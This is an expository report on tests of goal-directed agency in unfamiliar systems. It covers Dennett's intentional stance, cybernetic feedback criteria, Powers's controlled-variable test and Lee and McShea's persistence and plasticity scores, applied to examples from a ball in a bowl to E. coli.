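# Tests for goal-directed agency in unfamiliar systems

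## What a test of agency has to decide

Goal-directed agency is a system's capacity to act on its surroundings in pursuit of a goal. People and other animals are the familiar cases, but biologists, engineers and philosophers also apply the idea to single cells, insect colonies, control devices and computer programs. In these systems, the usual signs of purpose, such as a face, a gaze or a stated plan, are missing or hard to trust. Since the 1940s, researchers have therefore proposed operational tests of agency, which are explicit procedures for turning observations of a system into a verdict or a score. The tests come from cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), the philosophy of biology, artificial life and machine learning, and they often give conflicting results for the same system.

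A ball released partway up the side of a bowl rolls back to the bottom. An *E. coli* bacterium moved a short way from a source of sugar also makes its way back, though less directly. It swims in a roughly straight line, tumbles into a random new direction and swims off again. It tumbles less often while the sugar around it is getting stronger, so it drifts toward the source. Both the ball and the bacterium return to a place after being moved, yet most people would call only the bacterium goal-directed. There are several possible reasons: the bacterium spends its own energy, it senses something and changes its movement accordingly, its ancestors survived by doing the same, and it needs the sugar to stay alive. None of these is true of the ball, but an unfamiliar system may meet two of these conditions and fail the others.

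An agent is a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of a goal, though the tests differ over what this requires. A goal is a state that the system's behaviour serves to reach or keep. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour is organised around reaching or keeping such a state.

Two more terms come from decision theory and machine learning. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A crude policy for the bacterium needs only two numbers: the chance of a tumble in the next second when the sugar is rising, and the chance when it is not. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is for the goal in question. For the bacterium, that number could be the sugar concentration where the cell ends up. An observer can estimate a policy by watching the system, but a utility function is a hypothesis about what the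 behaviour is for, and it is easy to write one that fits the behaviour without explaining it. For any behaviour, including the ball's, one can write a function that gives 1 to exactly what happened and 0 to everything else, and by that standard the system performed perfectly. Much of the work of designing a test goes into ruling out such functions.

### Three questions that run together

Disputes over whether something is "really" an agent tend to mix up what agency is, what evidence would reveal it, and whether describing the system as an agent is useful. Naidoo (2023), in *What does it mean to be an agent?*, separates the meaning of agency from the markers that identify an agent. Rapport Munro, Allritz and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzees attribute agency to virtual animals, but not to self-propelled shapes*, start from the psychologist Alan Leslie's definition of an agent as something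 that has an internal source of energy, pursues goals while reacting to its surroundings, and does so on the basis of information. This defines agency but doesn't explain how an observer could tell from outside that a movement depends on information. Self-propelled movement is much easier to see, but it is rather weak evidence of agency, since a wind-up toy has it too.

A definition can also settle a case before anyone has observed the system. If only living things can be agents by definition, no robot or program can be one, whatever it does. *Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?* raises this objection to the view that mind and life coincide, and calls the view useless for researchers who study artificial systems.

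Describing a system as if it had goals can be useful even if it has none. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) recalls an electrician who explained how to protect a water pump from lightning by saying that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second best. The advice was sound, but few people would conclude from it that lightning has goals.

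### Dennett's three stances

Dennett's account of when such descriptions work has shaped most later discussion, and several of the tests are mathematical versions of it. It first appeared in *Intentional Systems* (1971), with a chess-playing computer as the main example. An opponent could in principle predict the machine's next move from the physical stance, by using the laws of physics to trace the effects of its inputs through the hardware, but this is hopeless in practice. From the design stance, the opponent ignores the materials, follows the program and assumes that every part works as designed. From the intentional stance, the opponent asks which move would be most rational, given the goal of checkmate and the information the machine has. Dennett held that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance, so treating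 the machine as a rational opponent was the only method left.

The later essay describes the intentional stance as a procedure. The observer first decides to treat the object as a rational agent. The observer then works out what the object ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and what it ought to desire on the same grounds. Finally, the observer predicts that the object will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs.

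But the procedure seems to work on anything. Dennett's own example is a lectern. Suppose it believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. We would then predict that it stays put, and it does. This is a verbal version of the empty utility function. Dennett replies that the stance adds no predictive power here, because we already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

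That reply makes predictive gain the criterion, and gain seems to depend on who is predicting. As Stephen Stich observes in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), any object then counts as an intentional system if assuming it is rational usefully predicts its behaviour. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict every human movement particle by particle. They would have no use for beliefs and desires, so from their standpoint people might not count as agents. Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something real. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, countless other finger movements and sounds would have had the same effect on the market, and only a description in terms of what the broker wants picks out what they have in common. Dennett accepts that people can choose whether to adopt the stance, but holds that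 how well it succeeds is an objective fact.

This is the most valuable part of the account for testing, because predictive success is an objective fact that can be measured. But the account does not specify how much success is enough, or which rival description the goal explanation has to outperform. The thermostat shows why that matters. Dennett is willing to grant it about half a dozen beliefs, but points out that the same device, wired to other inputs and outputs, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. The more senses and ways of acting the device has, the harder it is to move to another job without reorganising it, so the claim that it has beliefs about this particular room gradually gains content. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett looks instead at which behaviours a goal explanation groups together. An animal seeks food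 in many different ways, in response to different sensory inputs, and a purely physiological account is unlikely to reveal anything that these behaviours share and the rest of its behaviour lacks. A simple thermostat has only one sensor and one switch, so the mechanical account already covers everything it does.

Dennett also considered travellers who reach a distant planet and find things moving about, multiplying and reacting to events. The travellers could still apply the intentional stance to these things if they had reason to think that natural selection had shaped them. Selection would justify assuming that the creatures respond more or less suitably to the dangers and benefits around them. An observer of a computer-generated pattern that no selection process has shaped lacks this justification and must find some other reason for proposing one goal rather than another.

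### Why unaided judgement is a poor instrument

A test of agency gives a false positive when it classifies a non-agent as an agent, and a false negative when it misses an agent. People judging without a test make both kinds of error, and they often rely on cues that have little to do with goals.

The classic demonstration is a film of about two and a half minutes from Heider and Simmel's *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944). They cut a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc out of cardboard and animated them frame by frame around a rectangle with a section that opened like a door. They showed the film to three groups of undergraduate women. They asked the first group, of 34, only to write down what happened. All but one described the actions of living beings, mostly people but in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story, typically about two men and a woman. The exception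 wrote about triangles and rectangles, though she called the large triangle "he" towards the end. They told a second group, of 36, to interpret the movements as the actions of people, and 35 described the large triangle as aggressive, a bully, a villain or the like. A third group, of 44, received similar instructions but saw the film in reverse. All but two again reported human actions, though their stories varied far more.

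Only the first group's responses show what people do unprompted. Even then, people can write that a triangle is angry without believing it, just as they can follow a cartoon without believing it. The film does show that movement alone, without a face or body, can lead people to describe shapes in terms of goals. Heider and Simmel traced much of the effect to which object seemed to start each motion. The shapes moved on their own, but the door moved only when a shape touched it, so viewers always saw the shapes as moving the door.

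Later work narrows down which movements matter. Rapport Munro and colleagues had six chimpanzees lose virtual prey to on-screen competitors, which were either monkeys or plain geometric shapes, and either moved or stood still. The chimpanzees reacted more emotionally to the monkeys, while self-propulsion had no significant effect. The team sees a similar pattern in human infants and adults, for whom self-propelled movement without signs of internal control is not enough to suggest agency. This conflicts less with the 1944 film than it first appears to, because the chimpanzees' cube and pyramid glided along fixed straight paths, whereas the film's triangles and disc seemed to respond to one another. In *Shared and Individual Tuning Curves for Social Perception* (2026), viewers' descriptions shifted from independent movement to chasing as one shape headed more directly for another. Kawabe (2025),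 in *Implied object direction from eye location enhances animacy ratings but not detection of chasing behavior*, found that the placement of eyes on moving shapes made them seem more alive but did not help people detect a chase.

According to one common explanation, set out in *The Embodied Hijack* (Macrine, 2026), people see agents so readily because evolution favoured minds that err toward false alarms. An ancestor who mistook the wind for a predator lost a moment, but one who mistook a predator for the wind could lose their life. Some psychologists went further and proposed a built-in "hyperactive" agency detector, but the evidence for that is weaker. In *I see moving people*, Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol (2026) asked 74 participants whether they could see a walking figure, made only of moving dots, among distracting dots. Half of the displays contained a walker, but one group was told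 that 75% did and the other that 25% did. The group that expected more walkers answered "yes" more readily, and the gap between the groups roughly doubled from the least noisy displays to the noisiest (0.79 to 1.55 standard deviations). Yet more noise made people in general more inclined to answer "no", which would be unlikely if they had a detector that responded to the slightest hint of an agent. Over-attributing agency seems to require an expectation of agents as well as poor evidence.

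How a system is introduced can affect which mental capacities people attribute to it, even when the technology is the same. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) made three short videos, based on Dennett's three stances, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. They then asked 470 people, some of whom had seen no video, how far such models have each of 40 mental capacities, including intentions. On a seven-point scale, those who saw the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, against 2.40 in the other groups. The effect is modest, but it reappeared nine months later with 604 new participants. Macrine suspects a deeper cause in the case of chatbots, though this remains a hypothesis: throughout human evolution, fluent, responsive conversation came only from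 living bodies, so people still treat it as a sign of an agent even when they know better.

False negatives get less attention than false positives, but they may be the greater danger with unfamiliar systems. *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind* (Morewedge, Preston and Wegner, 2007) reports four studies in which people saw less mind in things that moved much faster or slower than humans do. In one study, 94 students watched a purple blob move down a street at a constant speed. When the animated people in the background moved much faster or slower than the blob, the students credited it with less intention, thought and consciousness than when the speeds matched. The difference was small, about 4% of the variation in ratings, and *Timescale Halo* (2014) offers the alternative explanation that average speed makes a target look better overall. On either explanation, the speed of the background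 affected how people judged the blob. Plants turn toward the light so slowly that most observers don't suspect a goal unless they see the movement sped up on film.

Whether it is worse to overestimate or underestimate a system's agency depends on how the verdict will be used. *There's Plenty of Room Right Here* (2023) argues that overestimating is no worse than underestimating, since both make one's dealings with the system less effective. For an ancestor listening for predators, however, missing one was much worse than a false alarm. This variation is a reason to prefer tests that give a score, and to let whoever uses the score decide where to draw the line.

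In everyday judgement, people also confuse agency with feeling. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) explains that psychologists who study how people perceive minds often distinguish agency from experience. The tests concern only agency, so classifying a bacterium as an agent doesn't imply that it feels hunger or that anyone owes it moral consideration. Dennett likewise argued that one can treat the chess computer as an intentional system whatever one thinks about its consciousness or moral agency.

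### Seven systems and five kinds of evidence

This report compares the tests on the same seven systems. They range from one that almost nobody would call an agent to several that informed people disagree about.

- A ball in a bowl returns to the lowest point after a push, through gravity and friction alone.
- A thermostat turns a heater on when the room is colder than a set temperature and off when it is warm enough.
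- *E. coli*, a bacterium of the gut, swims toward nutrients by changing how often it tumbles.
- A honeybee colony consists of thousands of insects that, with no individual in command, choose a nest site and keep their brood warm.
- Lenia is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change by one rule according to the cells around them, and some of its patterns glide across the grid while holding their shape.
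- A trained game-playing policy that no longer learns is a program with its training behind it, which now picks its moves by a fixed rule.
- A language-model agent is a text-generating model that runs in a loop with tools such as a web browser, working on a task that a user has described in words.

The tests differ most in the evidence they need. Some need responses to disturbance, such as whether a thermostat brings a room back to its set temperature after someone opens a window. Others need evidence of origin and self-maintenance, such as whether a bacterium's swimming evolved because it brought cells to food, and whether it helps keep this cell alive now. Tests that compare predictions need only a record of behaviour, which can show whether "it plays to win" predicts a game-playing policy's moves better than a mechanical rule does. Other tests require an experimenter to change the consequences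 of actions, for instance by making a winning move lose, and see whether the behaviour adapts. The remaining tests examine internal states, such as by looking for a representation of the goal inside a network. Few systems offer all five kinds of evidence. For example, nobody can rerun the evolution of *E. coli*, and a Lenia pattern has no internal state beyond its visible cells.

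## Feedback tests: does the system correct a disturbance?

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy plane would be when a shell reached it. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces one of the founding papers of cybernetics to this work. Wiener and Bigelow wrote the paper, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. It defines purpose by behaviour alone, so the observer ignores an object's internal structure and looks only at how outside events change the object and how the object changes its surroundings. The paper then sorts behaviour with four questions, and only behaviour that gets a "yes" goes on to the next one.

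| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy for its own output? | Active: a torpedo under power | Passive: a thrown stone, a soaring bird |
| Does the behaviour aim at some final condition? | Purposeful: a target-seeking torpedo | Purposeless: a roulette wheel, a clock |
| Do signals from the goal correct the behaviour while it is under way? | Feedback: the same torpedo | No feedback: a frog's strike at a fly |
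| Does the behaviour anticipate where the goal will be? | Predictive: a cat heading off a mouse | Non-predictive: an amoeba following a source |

The second question, whether the behaviour is purposeful, matters most, and Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that their answer to it is vague. They call behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to another object or event. They make this more precise through negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls what the object does next. They suggest that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, but this is hard to reconcile with the frog, whose strike is too fast to correct. They argue that the behaviour needs signals from the goal at some time, and the frog does see the fly before it strikes.

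A feedback loop can also make an error larger. A thermostat with its heater wired in reverse would drive the room away from the set temperature. A light-seeking machine that overshoots may turn too far back the other way, and its swings can grow until it misses the light altogether. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that coordinates movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The patient clearly has a goal, but a test that counts only successful corrections would not detect it.

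Later definitions tried to capture purpose without requiring a feedback loop. Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) uses a relation he called directive correlation. For example, when a gun automatically aims at a plane, the plane's earlier path affects both where the plane will be and where the gun points. If the plane had taken a different path, within limits, the gun would have pointed somewhere else and still hit it. The aim for one path would have missed a plane on the other. A response is directively correlated with its circumstances when both depend on an earlier event in such a way that they still match, and still produce the outcome, when that event varies. This definition covers the frog, because the direction of its strike depends on where the fly was.

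The philosopher Richard Braithwaite, in *Scientific Explanation* (1953), focused on the range of circumstances in which a system reaches the same end, which he called its variancy. The wider this range, the more plastic the behaviour. Plasticity is the ability to reach a goal from different starting points or by different routes. Ernest Nagel's *The Structure of Science* (1961) added an account of how the parts of a system compensate for one another. His main example was the water in mammals' blood, which stays at about 90%. After a drink, the kidneys remove more water and the muscles release less. After heavy sweating, the kidneys remove less and the muscles release more. Drinking or sweating alone would upset the balance, but these adjustments restore it. This tendency to return toward a goal after a perturbation is persistence. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*,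 turned persistence and plasticity into numerical measures.

### Powers's test for the controlled variable

None of these definitions tells an experimenter exactly what to do. The control theorist William Powers developed a full procedure, the test for the controlled variable. It rests on the idea that a control system keeps something that it senses close to a preferred value, the reference level, and varies its actions as much as it needs to. Powers (1995), in *Controlled versus controlling; a tutorial*, describes the test in roughly these steps:

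1. Guess which variable the system is controlling. This has to be something that can vary, such as a car's speed or direction, rather than "the car".
2. Disturb the variable, or wait until something else does.
3. Use physics to predict how far the variable would move if nothing resisted.
4. Measure how far it actually moves. If the system controls it, the effect should be at least ten times smaller than predicted.
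5. Trace the resistance to the system's own actions.
6. Prevent the system from sensing the variable and repeat the disturbance. The resistance should disappear. If it continues, the guess was wrong.

The reference level is then the value at which the system's actions no longer push the variable either way.

Suppose a room loses 100 watts of heat for every degree it is warmer than the outside air. It is 10°C outside, and a heater controlled by a thermostat keeps the room at 20°C with an average output of 1,000 watts. Overnight, the outside temperature drops to 0°C. If the heater's output stayed the same, the room would settle at 10°C, so the predicted fall is 10 degrees. The observed fall is only 0.3 degrees, because the heater's average output has risen to 1,970 watts, as the electricity meter shows. Finally, the experimenter seals the thermostat's sensor in a box that stays at a constant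 temperature. The heater now remains either on or off, and the room warms and cools with the weather. The thermostat passes every step, and its reference level is about 20°C.

Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, derives a formula for how much of a disturbance gets through:

remaining deviation = predicted effect without resistance / (1 − G)

Here G is the loop gain, which measures how strongly a change in the variable feeds back on itself through the system's response. It is zero if there is no feedback and negative if the response opposes the change. For the thermostat, 0.3 = 10 / (1 − G), so G is about −32. A drop of one degree would trigger enough extra heat to warm the room by 32 degrees. Powers estimated that practised people doing a simple tracking task have a negative gain of magnitude at least 30, which leaves only about 3% of a disturbance uncorrected.

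In that task, people used a control stick to keep a bar of light level with the centre of a screen. A computer added a slowly changing random disturbance to the bar's position. People could detect the disturbance only through its effect on the bar. The bar strayed from its target by about 2% of the full range. The stick's movements were almost a mirror image of the disturbance, with a correlation normally above 0.99, but the correlation between the bar and the stick was normally below 0.1. An experimenter who looked only for correlations between what people saw and what they did would have concluded that the bar hardly mattered, although it was their only source of information about the disturbance.

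The test can also identify a goal that the experimenter doesn't know in advance. Powers showed people four bars, each with its own disturbance, and a stick that moved two of them up and the other two down. Each person chose one bar and held it steady. For every bar, Powers calculated how much its position would vary if the stick and the disturbance were unrelated, and compared this with how much it actually varied. His stability factor is zero if the two match and negative if the bar varies less than expected. In ten-minute runs, it was typically between −4 and −9 for the chosen bar and close to zero for the others. In short runs, the other bars could score anywhere from −1 to +1, so a brief observation can mislead. When he hid the chosen bar behind a strip of cardboard, the person could no longer hold it steady, but hiding the others had no effect.

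The same reasoning applies to animals that can't follow instructions. Suppose a rat has to press a lever ten times for each food pellet, and settles at 20 presses and two pellets a minute. If it is controlling its rate of food, one free pellet a minute should halve its pressing, and two should stop it. Powers reports that experiments support the prediction that pressing stops once free food arrives as fast as the animal had been earning it.

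The test's weak point is the initial guess about which variable the system controls. People in the four-bar experiment could also hold the gap between two bars constant, or keep three bars in a straight line. When someone holds a gap constant, both bars drift up and down together, so testing either bar's position shows no control. A negative result therefore rules out only the variable the experimenter tested, which is a serious limitation with an unfamiliar system.

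A positive result reveals little about how the system works. When Powers changed the link between stick and bar so that equal stick movements no longer had equal effects, people adjusted their movements to compensate, and most noticed nothing. The equipment determined the relation between disturbance and response, so two systems with very different internal workings could produce the same relation.

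### The ball in the bowl

A marble in a bowl meets several of these criteria, even though it should be an easy case. Bedau points out in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that the marble is plastic, since it reaches the bottom from many starting points, and persistent, since it returns there after a push.

Whether the ball passes Powers's test depends on the prediction in step 3. Suppose the bowl curves with a radius of about 10 centimetres, and someone pushes the ball sideways with a steady force of a tenth of its weight. On a level table, with little to slow it down, the ball would travel more than 30 centimetres in the first second and keep going. In the bowl, it settles about 1 centimetre from the centre. If the prediction leaves out the bowl, the ball seems to be controlling its position, because the push has had less than a thirtieth of its expected effect. Once the prediction includes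 the bowl's slope, the expected displacement is also 1 centimetre, and the ball no longer seems to resist the push.

Powers's instructions favour the second prediction, because he tells the experimenter to start by examining the environment, and the bowl is part of the ball's environment. But Bedau treats the marble and the bowl as a single system, so the restoring force comes from within the system, as the heat does in a room with a thermostat. The thermostat calculation involved a similar choice, since it left out the heater's response but kept the insulation of the walls.

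The sensing step is more helpful here. An experimenter can block a thermostat's sensor and leave the heater intact. The ball has no separate sensor, because its displacement produces the restoring force directly, and an experimenter can remove that force only by removing the slope or gravity. The full test seems to exclude the ball even if the bowl is part of the system. However, the sensing step helps only if the observer can tell which part of a system is the sensor.

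Another approach is to ask where the energy comes from. Rosenblueth and colleagues would classify the ball as passive, since the energy of its return comes from whatever displaced it. But their rule also excludes the soaring bird, which steers using energy that stays in the air around it. Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021), in *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, define a goal as a state far from equilibrium, which a system can reach and maintain only by continuing to use energy. The ball doesn't meet this definition because it simply comes to rest. The definition handles the bird better than the earlier rule does, because the energy may come from outside the system. They count sailing as goal-directed, for example, because a boat can zigzag against the wind that drives it, while a leaf goes wherever the wind blows.

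Nagel looked for the difference in how a system's parts relate to one another. His example was the Watt governor, whose spinning arms spread as a steam engine speeds up, reducing the engine's steam supply. If someone disconnects the governor, the engine can run at any speed with the arms at any spread. No law of nature links the two, so the link must come from how the machine is built. He argued that the disturbing and restoring forces on a simple pendulum or a ball are not independent in this way.

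Bedau tries several versions of this condition and finds a counterexample to each. If a goal-directed system needs only two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because the band's length varies with the temperature as well as gravity acting on the weight. If it needs two independent restoring forces, a steel pendulum above a magnet qualifies. If the restoring force must be independent of the disturbing force, genuine control systems fail, because they work by matching one to the other. Nagel's final version therefore disregards any match that the system itself brings about. But the ball in the bowl then qualifies again, because the match between push and restoring force also depends on the bowl and disappears if someone smashes it. Bedau attributes these failures to the attempt to define goals without reference to value.

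The biologist Ernst Mayr (1974) asked instead what guides the process. He called a process teleomatic if it reaches its end automatically through physical laws, as a falling stone does, and teleonomic if a program guides it, such as an organism's genetic program. On this view, the ball's return is teleomatic and the swimming of *E. coli* is teleonomic. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited* (Suppes, 2012) summarises Nagel's objections. Nagel argued that the usual definitions of a goal-directed process don't mention programs, and that having a program isn't enough to make a process goal-directed. A program controls the knee-jerk reflex, for example, but the reflex lacks persistence. He also found it hard to apply Mayr's further distinction between closed programs, which are complete from the start, and open ones, which can take in new information. Mayr's proposal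 is also hard to apply in practice because an observer has to find the program, and a system's response to disturbance may not reveal whether it has one.

Nagel refused to accept that the ball has a goal, because the term "goal-directed" would then apply to nearly every process and distinguish nothing. Yet he doubted that the line between goal-directed and other processes always has an objective basis. In a passage that Suppes quotes, he points out that before Newton people thought falling bodies were goal-directed, heading for their natural place, and that better physics led people to reclassify them.

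### Missing and impossible goals

Feedback tests check for success, so they work poorly for goals that a system never reaches. A knight may spend his life searching for the Holy Grail even if it doesn't exist. Rosenblueth and colleagues define a goal partly as a relation to another object or event and require signals from it, but a nonexistent Grail can't stand in a relation to the knight or send him signals. Scheffler (1963) raised this problem of the missing goal-object with the case of a cat crouching at a mousehole where nothing comes out, which Tugby (2024) discusses at length in *The property of goal-directedness*. The crouching alone doesn't show whether the cat is after a mouse or a bird.

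Asking what the cat would do if a mouse appeared doesn't settle whether it was waiting for one. The cat might chase the mouse and adjust to its movements, but Scheffler noted that it would also go for a bowl of cream, which doesn't make cream the purpose of its crouching. The test can also miss a real goal. Tugby imagines an owner who offers the cat some salmon just as the mouse appears, so that the cat loses interest in a mouse it really had been waiting for. Adding "unless something gets in the way" doesn't help if that covers anything that might stop the cat, because the claim would then be true whatever the cat did.

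These objections are stronger against a definition than against a test. An experimenter can keep the salmon away, repeat the trial, and see whether the cat waits only at holes that smell of mice. If it does, that wouldn't prove what the crouching is for, but it could make cream a much less likely goal.

Another reply is that the goal is inside the system. For Powers, a goal is a reference signal that specifies what the system is to perceive, even if that doesn't exist yet. This explains the knight's case, but Powers's test couldn't detect a goal like the knight's, because it identifies goals by finding variables that a system successfully controls. Tugby also finds it hard to see how simple goal-directed systems could contain representations of their goals.

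Systematic failure is harder to deal with. The philosopher Douglas Ehring (1984) described a bird of prey that regularly misses its mark and only wounds its victims. Its goal is to kill, but both what it does and what it would do suggest that its goal is to wound. More trials of the same kind would only strengthen the wrong conclusion. An observer might learn more from what ends the behaviour. If the bird keeps attacking wounded prey but stops when something else kills it, wounding is probably not the goal. Even this test may fail if the goal is impossible. Someone who tries to square the circle with a compass and straightedge will fail under all conditions, so no experiment can show what happens when they succeed.

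Tugby proposes treating goal-directedness as a disposition, like fragility. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and a system could likewise be directed toward an outcome even if that outcome never occurs. What the cat would do if a mouse appeared is then a symptom of its goal-directedness rather than its definition. This explains how the bird can have a goal it never achieves, but not how an observer could find out which disposition the bird has. Tugby leaves open whether the account can cover impossible goals. The account also needs to require a minimum of plasticity and persistence, because otherwise most or all dispositions might count as goal-directed.

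The philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman offer a related idea that is easier to turn into a test. They hold that something has a disposition if it would respond in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases, though critics worry that "suitable" makes this trivial. To test the cat, an experimenter would vary the mice, the holes and the distractions, and record how often it catches a mouse. An occasional distraction by salmon would lower the cat's score without settling whether it is goal-directed. This fits Tugby's view that goal-directedness comes in degrees.

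## Measuring persistence and plasticity in movement

Lee and McShea calculate persistence and plasticity from recorded paths, such as the positions of a swimming bacterium every half-second. The observer has to know where the goal is but doesn't have to disturb anything. Persistence is supposed to be recovery after a perturbation, but they argue that the nature of the perturbation doesn't matter. Every recorded position can therefore serve as the start of a new recovery, whether a current or a random tumble left the bacterium there, and persistence depends on whether it then tends to move toward the goal.

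The formula for persistence is:

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

N is the number of moves, G is the number of moves that bring the system closer to the goal, and R is the share of moves that would bring it closer if it moved at random. P is 0 if the system moves at random and 1 if every move brings it closer to the goal.

R depends on the shape of the space. Lee and McShea illustrate this with a six-by-six grid on which a system can move only to a neighbouring point along the grid lines. At an open point, one of the four possible moves leads closer to the goal if the point is in line with it (R = 0.25), and two do if it is not (R = 0.5). At a point on the edge, one of three moves leads closer (R = 0.33). At a point in the corner, every possible move leads closer (R = 1), so even an aimless system would have to approach the goal. Persistence is then undefined because the formula divides by zero.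 Because persistence is corrected for R, a system that makes half its moves toward the goal has a persistence of 0 where R is 0.5, but 0.33 where R is 0.25.

Plasticity has a simpler formula:

Q = 1/S

S is the slope of a line fitted to path length against starting distance. If a system goes straight to the goal, each extra centimetre of starting distance adds one centimetre to its path, so S and Q are both 1. If each extra centimetre adds four, S is 4 and Q is 0.25. Earlier definitions required only that a system could reach its goal from different starting points. Lee and McShea measure efficiency instead because, on a line or a flat surface, even a random walker eventually reaches the goal if nothing blocks or repels it. Q has no correction for chance because random walks vary too much in length to provide a stable baseline.

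The two scores can differ widely. Someone who zigzags toward a goal in tiny steps, nearly all of which bring them slightly closer, has high persistence and low plasticity. The reverse is true of someone who mostly shuffles sideways but occasionally dashes straight for the goal.

### Bacteria and a hidden heat source

In their first demonstration, Lee and McShea analysed recordings of *E. coli* in a narrow channel. The channel connected two reservoirs, only one of which contained a chemical that attracts the bacteria, so the concentration rose steadily from one end to the other. They divided the channel's length of 1,022 units into bands and counted about 265,000 half-second moves. Nothing limited movement along the channel, so they set R at 0.5. Persistence was about 0.04 in most bands. It was close to zero at the high-concentration end and 0.16 at the other, which they attribute to a bias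 in which tracks the analysis kept.

Rearranging the formula shows how slight this tendency is:

G/N = R + P(1 − R) = 0.5 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.52

Of every 100 moves, 52 went toward the chemical, compared with the 50 expected by chance. A single bacterium makes 120 moves in a minute, so about 62 would go toward the chemical instead of 60. Chance alone typically shifts that count by five or six, so nobody could detect the tendency by watching one bacterium for a minute. Lee and McShea could detect it because most bands contained around 25,000 moves.

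The score also depends on how the observer divides a path into moves. Over longer intervals, the random turns partly cancel out while the drift toward the chemical adds up, so the same swimming would get a higher score. The figure of 0.04 describes half-second moves in this channel and is not a fixed property of the species.

The plasticity test used two arbitrary goal lines across the channel and measured the paths of bacteria that reached them. For one line, each extra unit of starting distance added 1.40 units to the path, which gives a Q of 0.714. For the other line, at a higher concentration, each extra unit added 1.99 units, which gives a Q of 0.502.

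These figures leave out every bacterium that didn't reach the line while the camera was tracking it. Lee and McShea see no reason to think this biases the slope, but the omission probably makes the bacteria look more efficient than they are. Those that start farther away and wander are the most likely to be left out. Even a bacterium swimming at random would have taken a fairly direct path if it happened to cross the line quickly. A control recording without the chemical would show how much of the score comes from this selection.

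In the second demonstration, one person searched by touch for a heat source hidden under a metal plate. The person started at the centre of a 17-by-9 grid and moved a finger along the grid lines, about 2.5 centimetres at a time, until they reached the source. They did this 40 times, with the source in a new place each time. Persistence ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 at distances of up to about 12 grid units and was highest near the source. Between one and two units away, for example, 89 of 136 moves led closer and R was 0.38, so persistence was 0.44. Beyond 12 units the scores varied from −0.24 to 1, but they came from only 38 moves.

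On average, the person first felt the heat about 3.9 units from the source, yet persistence stayed above zero well beyond that distance. Lee and McShea explain that the person could see the edges of the plate and tended to turn away from them toward unexplored areas. Their calculation of R allowed for the edges as physical barriers but not for this habit. A system can therefore get a positive score by searching sensibly, even before it receives any signal from the goal.

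Plasticity was 0.176, calculated from a slope of 5.67, though the paper's discussion gives it as 0.181. Much of the extra path length probably came from searching before the person could feel any heat. The method also lowers the score somewhat because it measures starting distance in a straight line but path length along the grid, so even a perfect searcher would have scored about 0.71 for sources on a diagonal.

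The bacteria had lower persistence than the person but higher plasticity. Lee and McShea take this as evidence that the two properties are partly independent, although they warn against comparing the species across such different experiments. The example of the zigzagging walker supports their point better because it doesn't depend on that comparison.

### A perfect score for the ball

A ball in a bowl coated with honey would roll slowly to the bottom without overshooting. Every move brings it closer, so G/N is 1, and P = (1 − R)/(1 − R) = 1 for any R below 1. The ball's path is as long as its starting distance from the bottom, so Q is also 1. Measurement error might lower both scores slightly, but they would stay near the maximum. A thermostat that steadily warms a cold room to the set temperature would score equally well, with temperature in place of position, and both would score far higher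 than *E. coli*.

This doesn't refute Lee and McShea, who designed the measures for systems that people already accept as goal-directed. They set no threshold, and they state that the scores can't by themselves show whether a system is goal-directed, so a high score is not enough to show that an unfamiliar system has a goal. The measures are suited to comparisons under similar conditions, such as between two related species of migrating bird or two generations of floor-sweeping robot.

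The correction for chance could exclude the ball, but only if the observer treats the bowl's slope as separate from the goal. Lee and McShea factor out boundaries and forces that don't come from the goal. If the observer counts the slope as one of these, an aimless object would also roll to the bottom, so R is 1 and persistence is undefined, as in the corner of the grid. If the observer instead counts the slope as what guides the ball to its goal, persistence is 1. Powers's test involved a similar choice about the bowl.

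### Field theory

In McShea's own account of goal-directedness, called field theory, a goal-directed system consists of something small moving within a larger field that directs it, so the slope or gravity guides the ball. *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* (Babcock and McShea, 2023) uses the example of dung beetles. A beetle that has collected a ball of dung walks in a straight line away from the pile, where other beetles might steal it, and at night it steers by the Milky Way. When researchers fitted beetles with shields that blocked their view of the sky, the beetles became disoriented. A beetle needs its brain and legs to walk, but the information about direction comes from the sky. Because the field covers a wide area, it can guide the beetle from many starting points and after many detours, which would explain both plasticity and persistence.

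Babcock and McShea accept that a ball in a bowl is goal-directed, but only minimally, because it is so simple. The formulas for P and Q don't take simplicity into account, however, and they give the ball the highest scores. Ranking it low, as field theory does, would require an additional measure of complexity.

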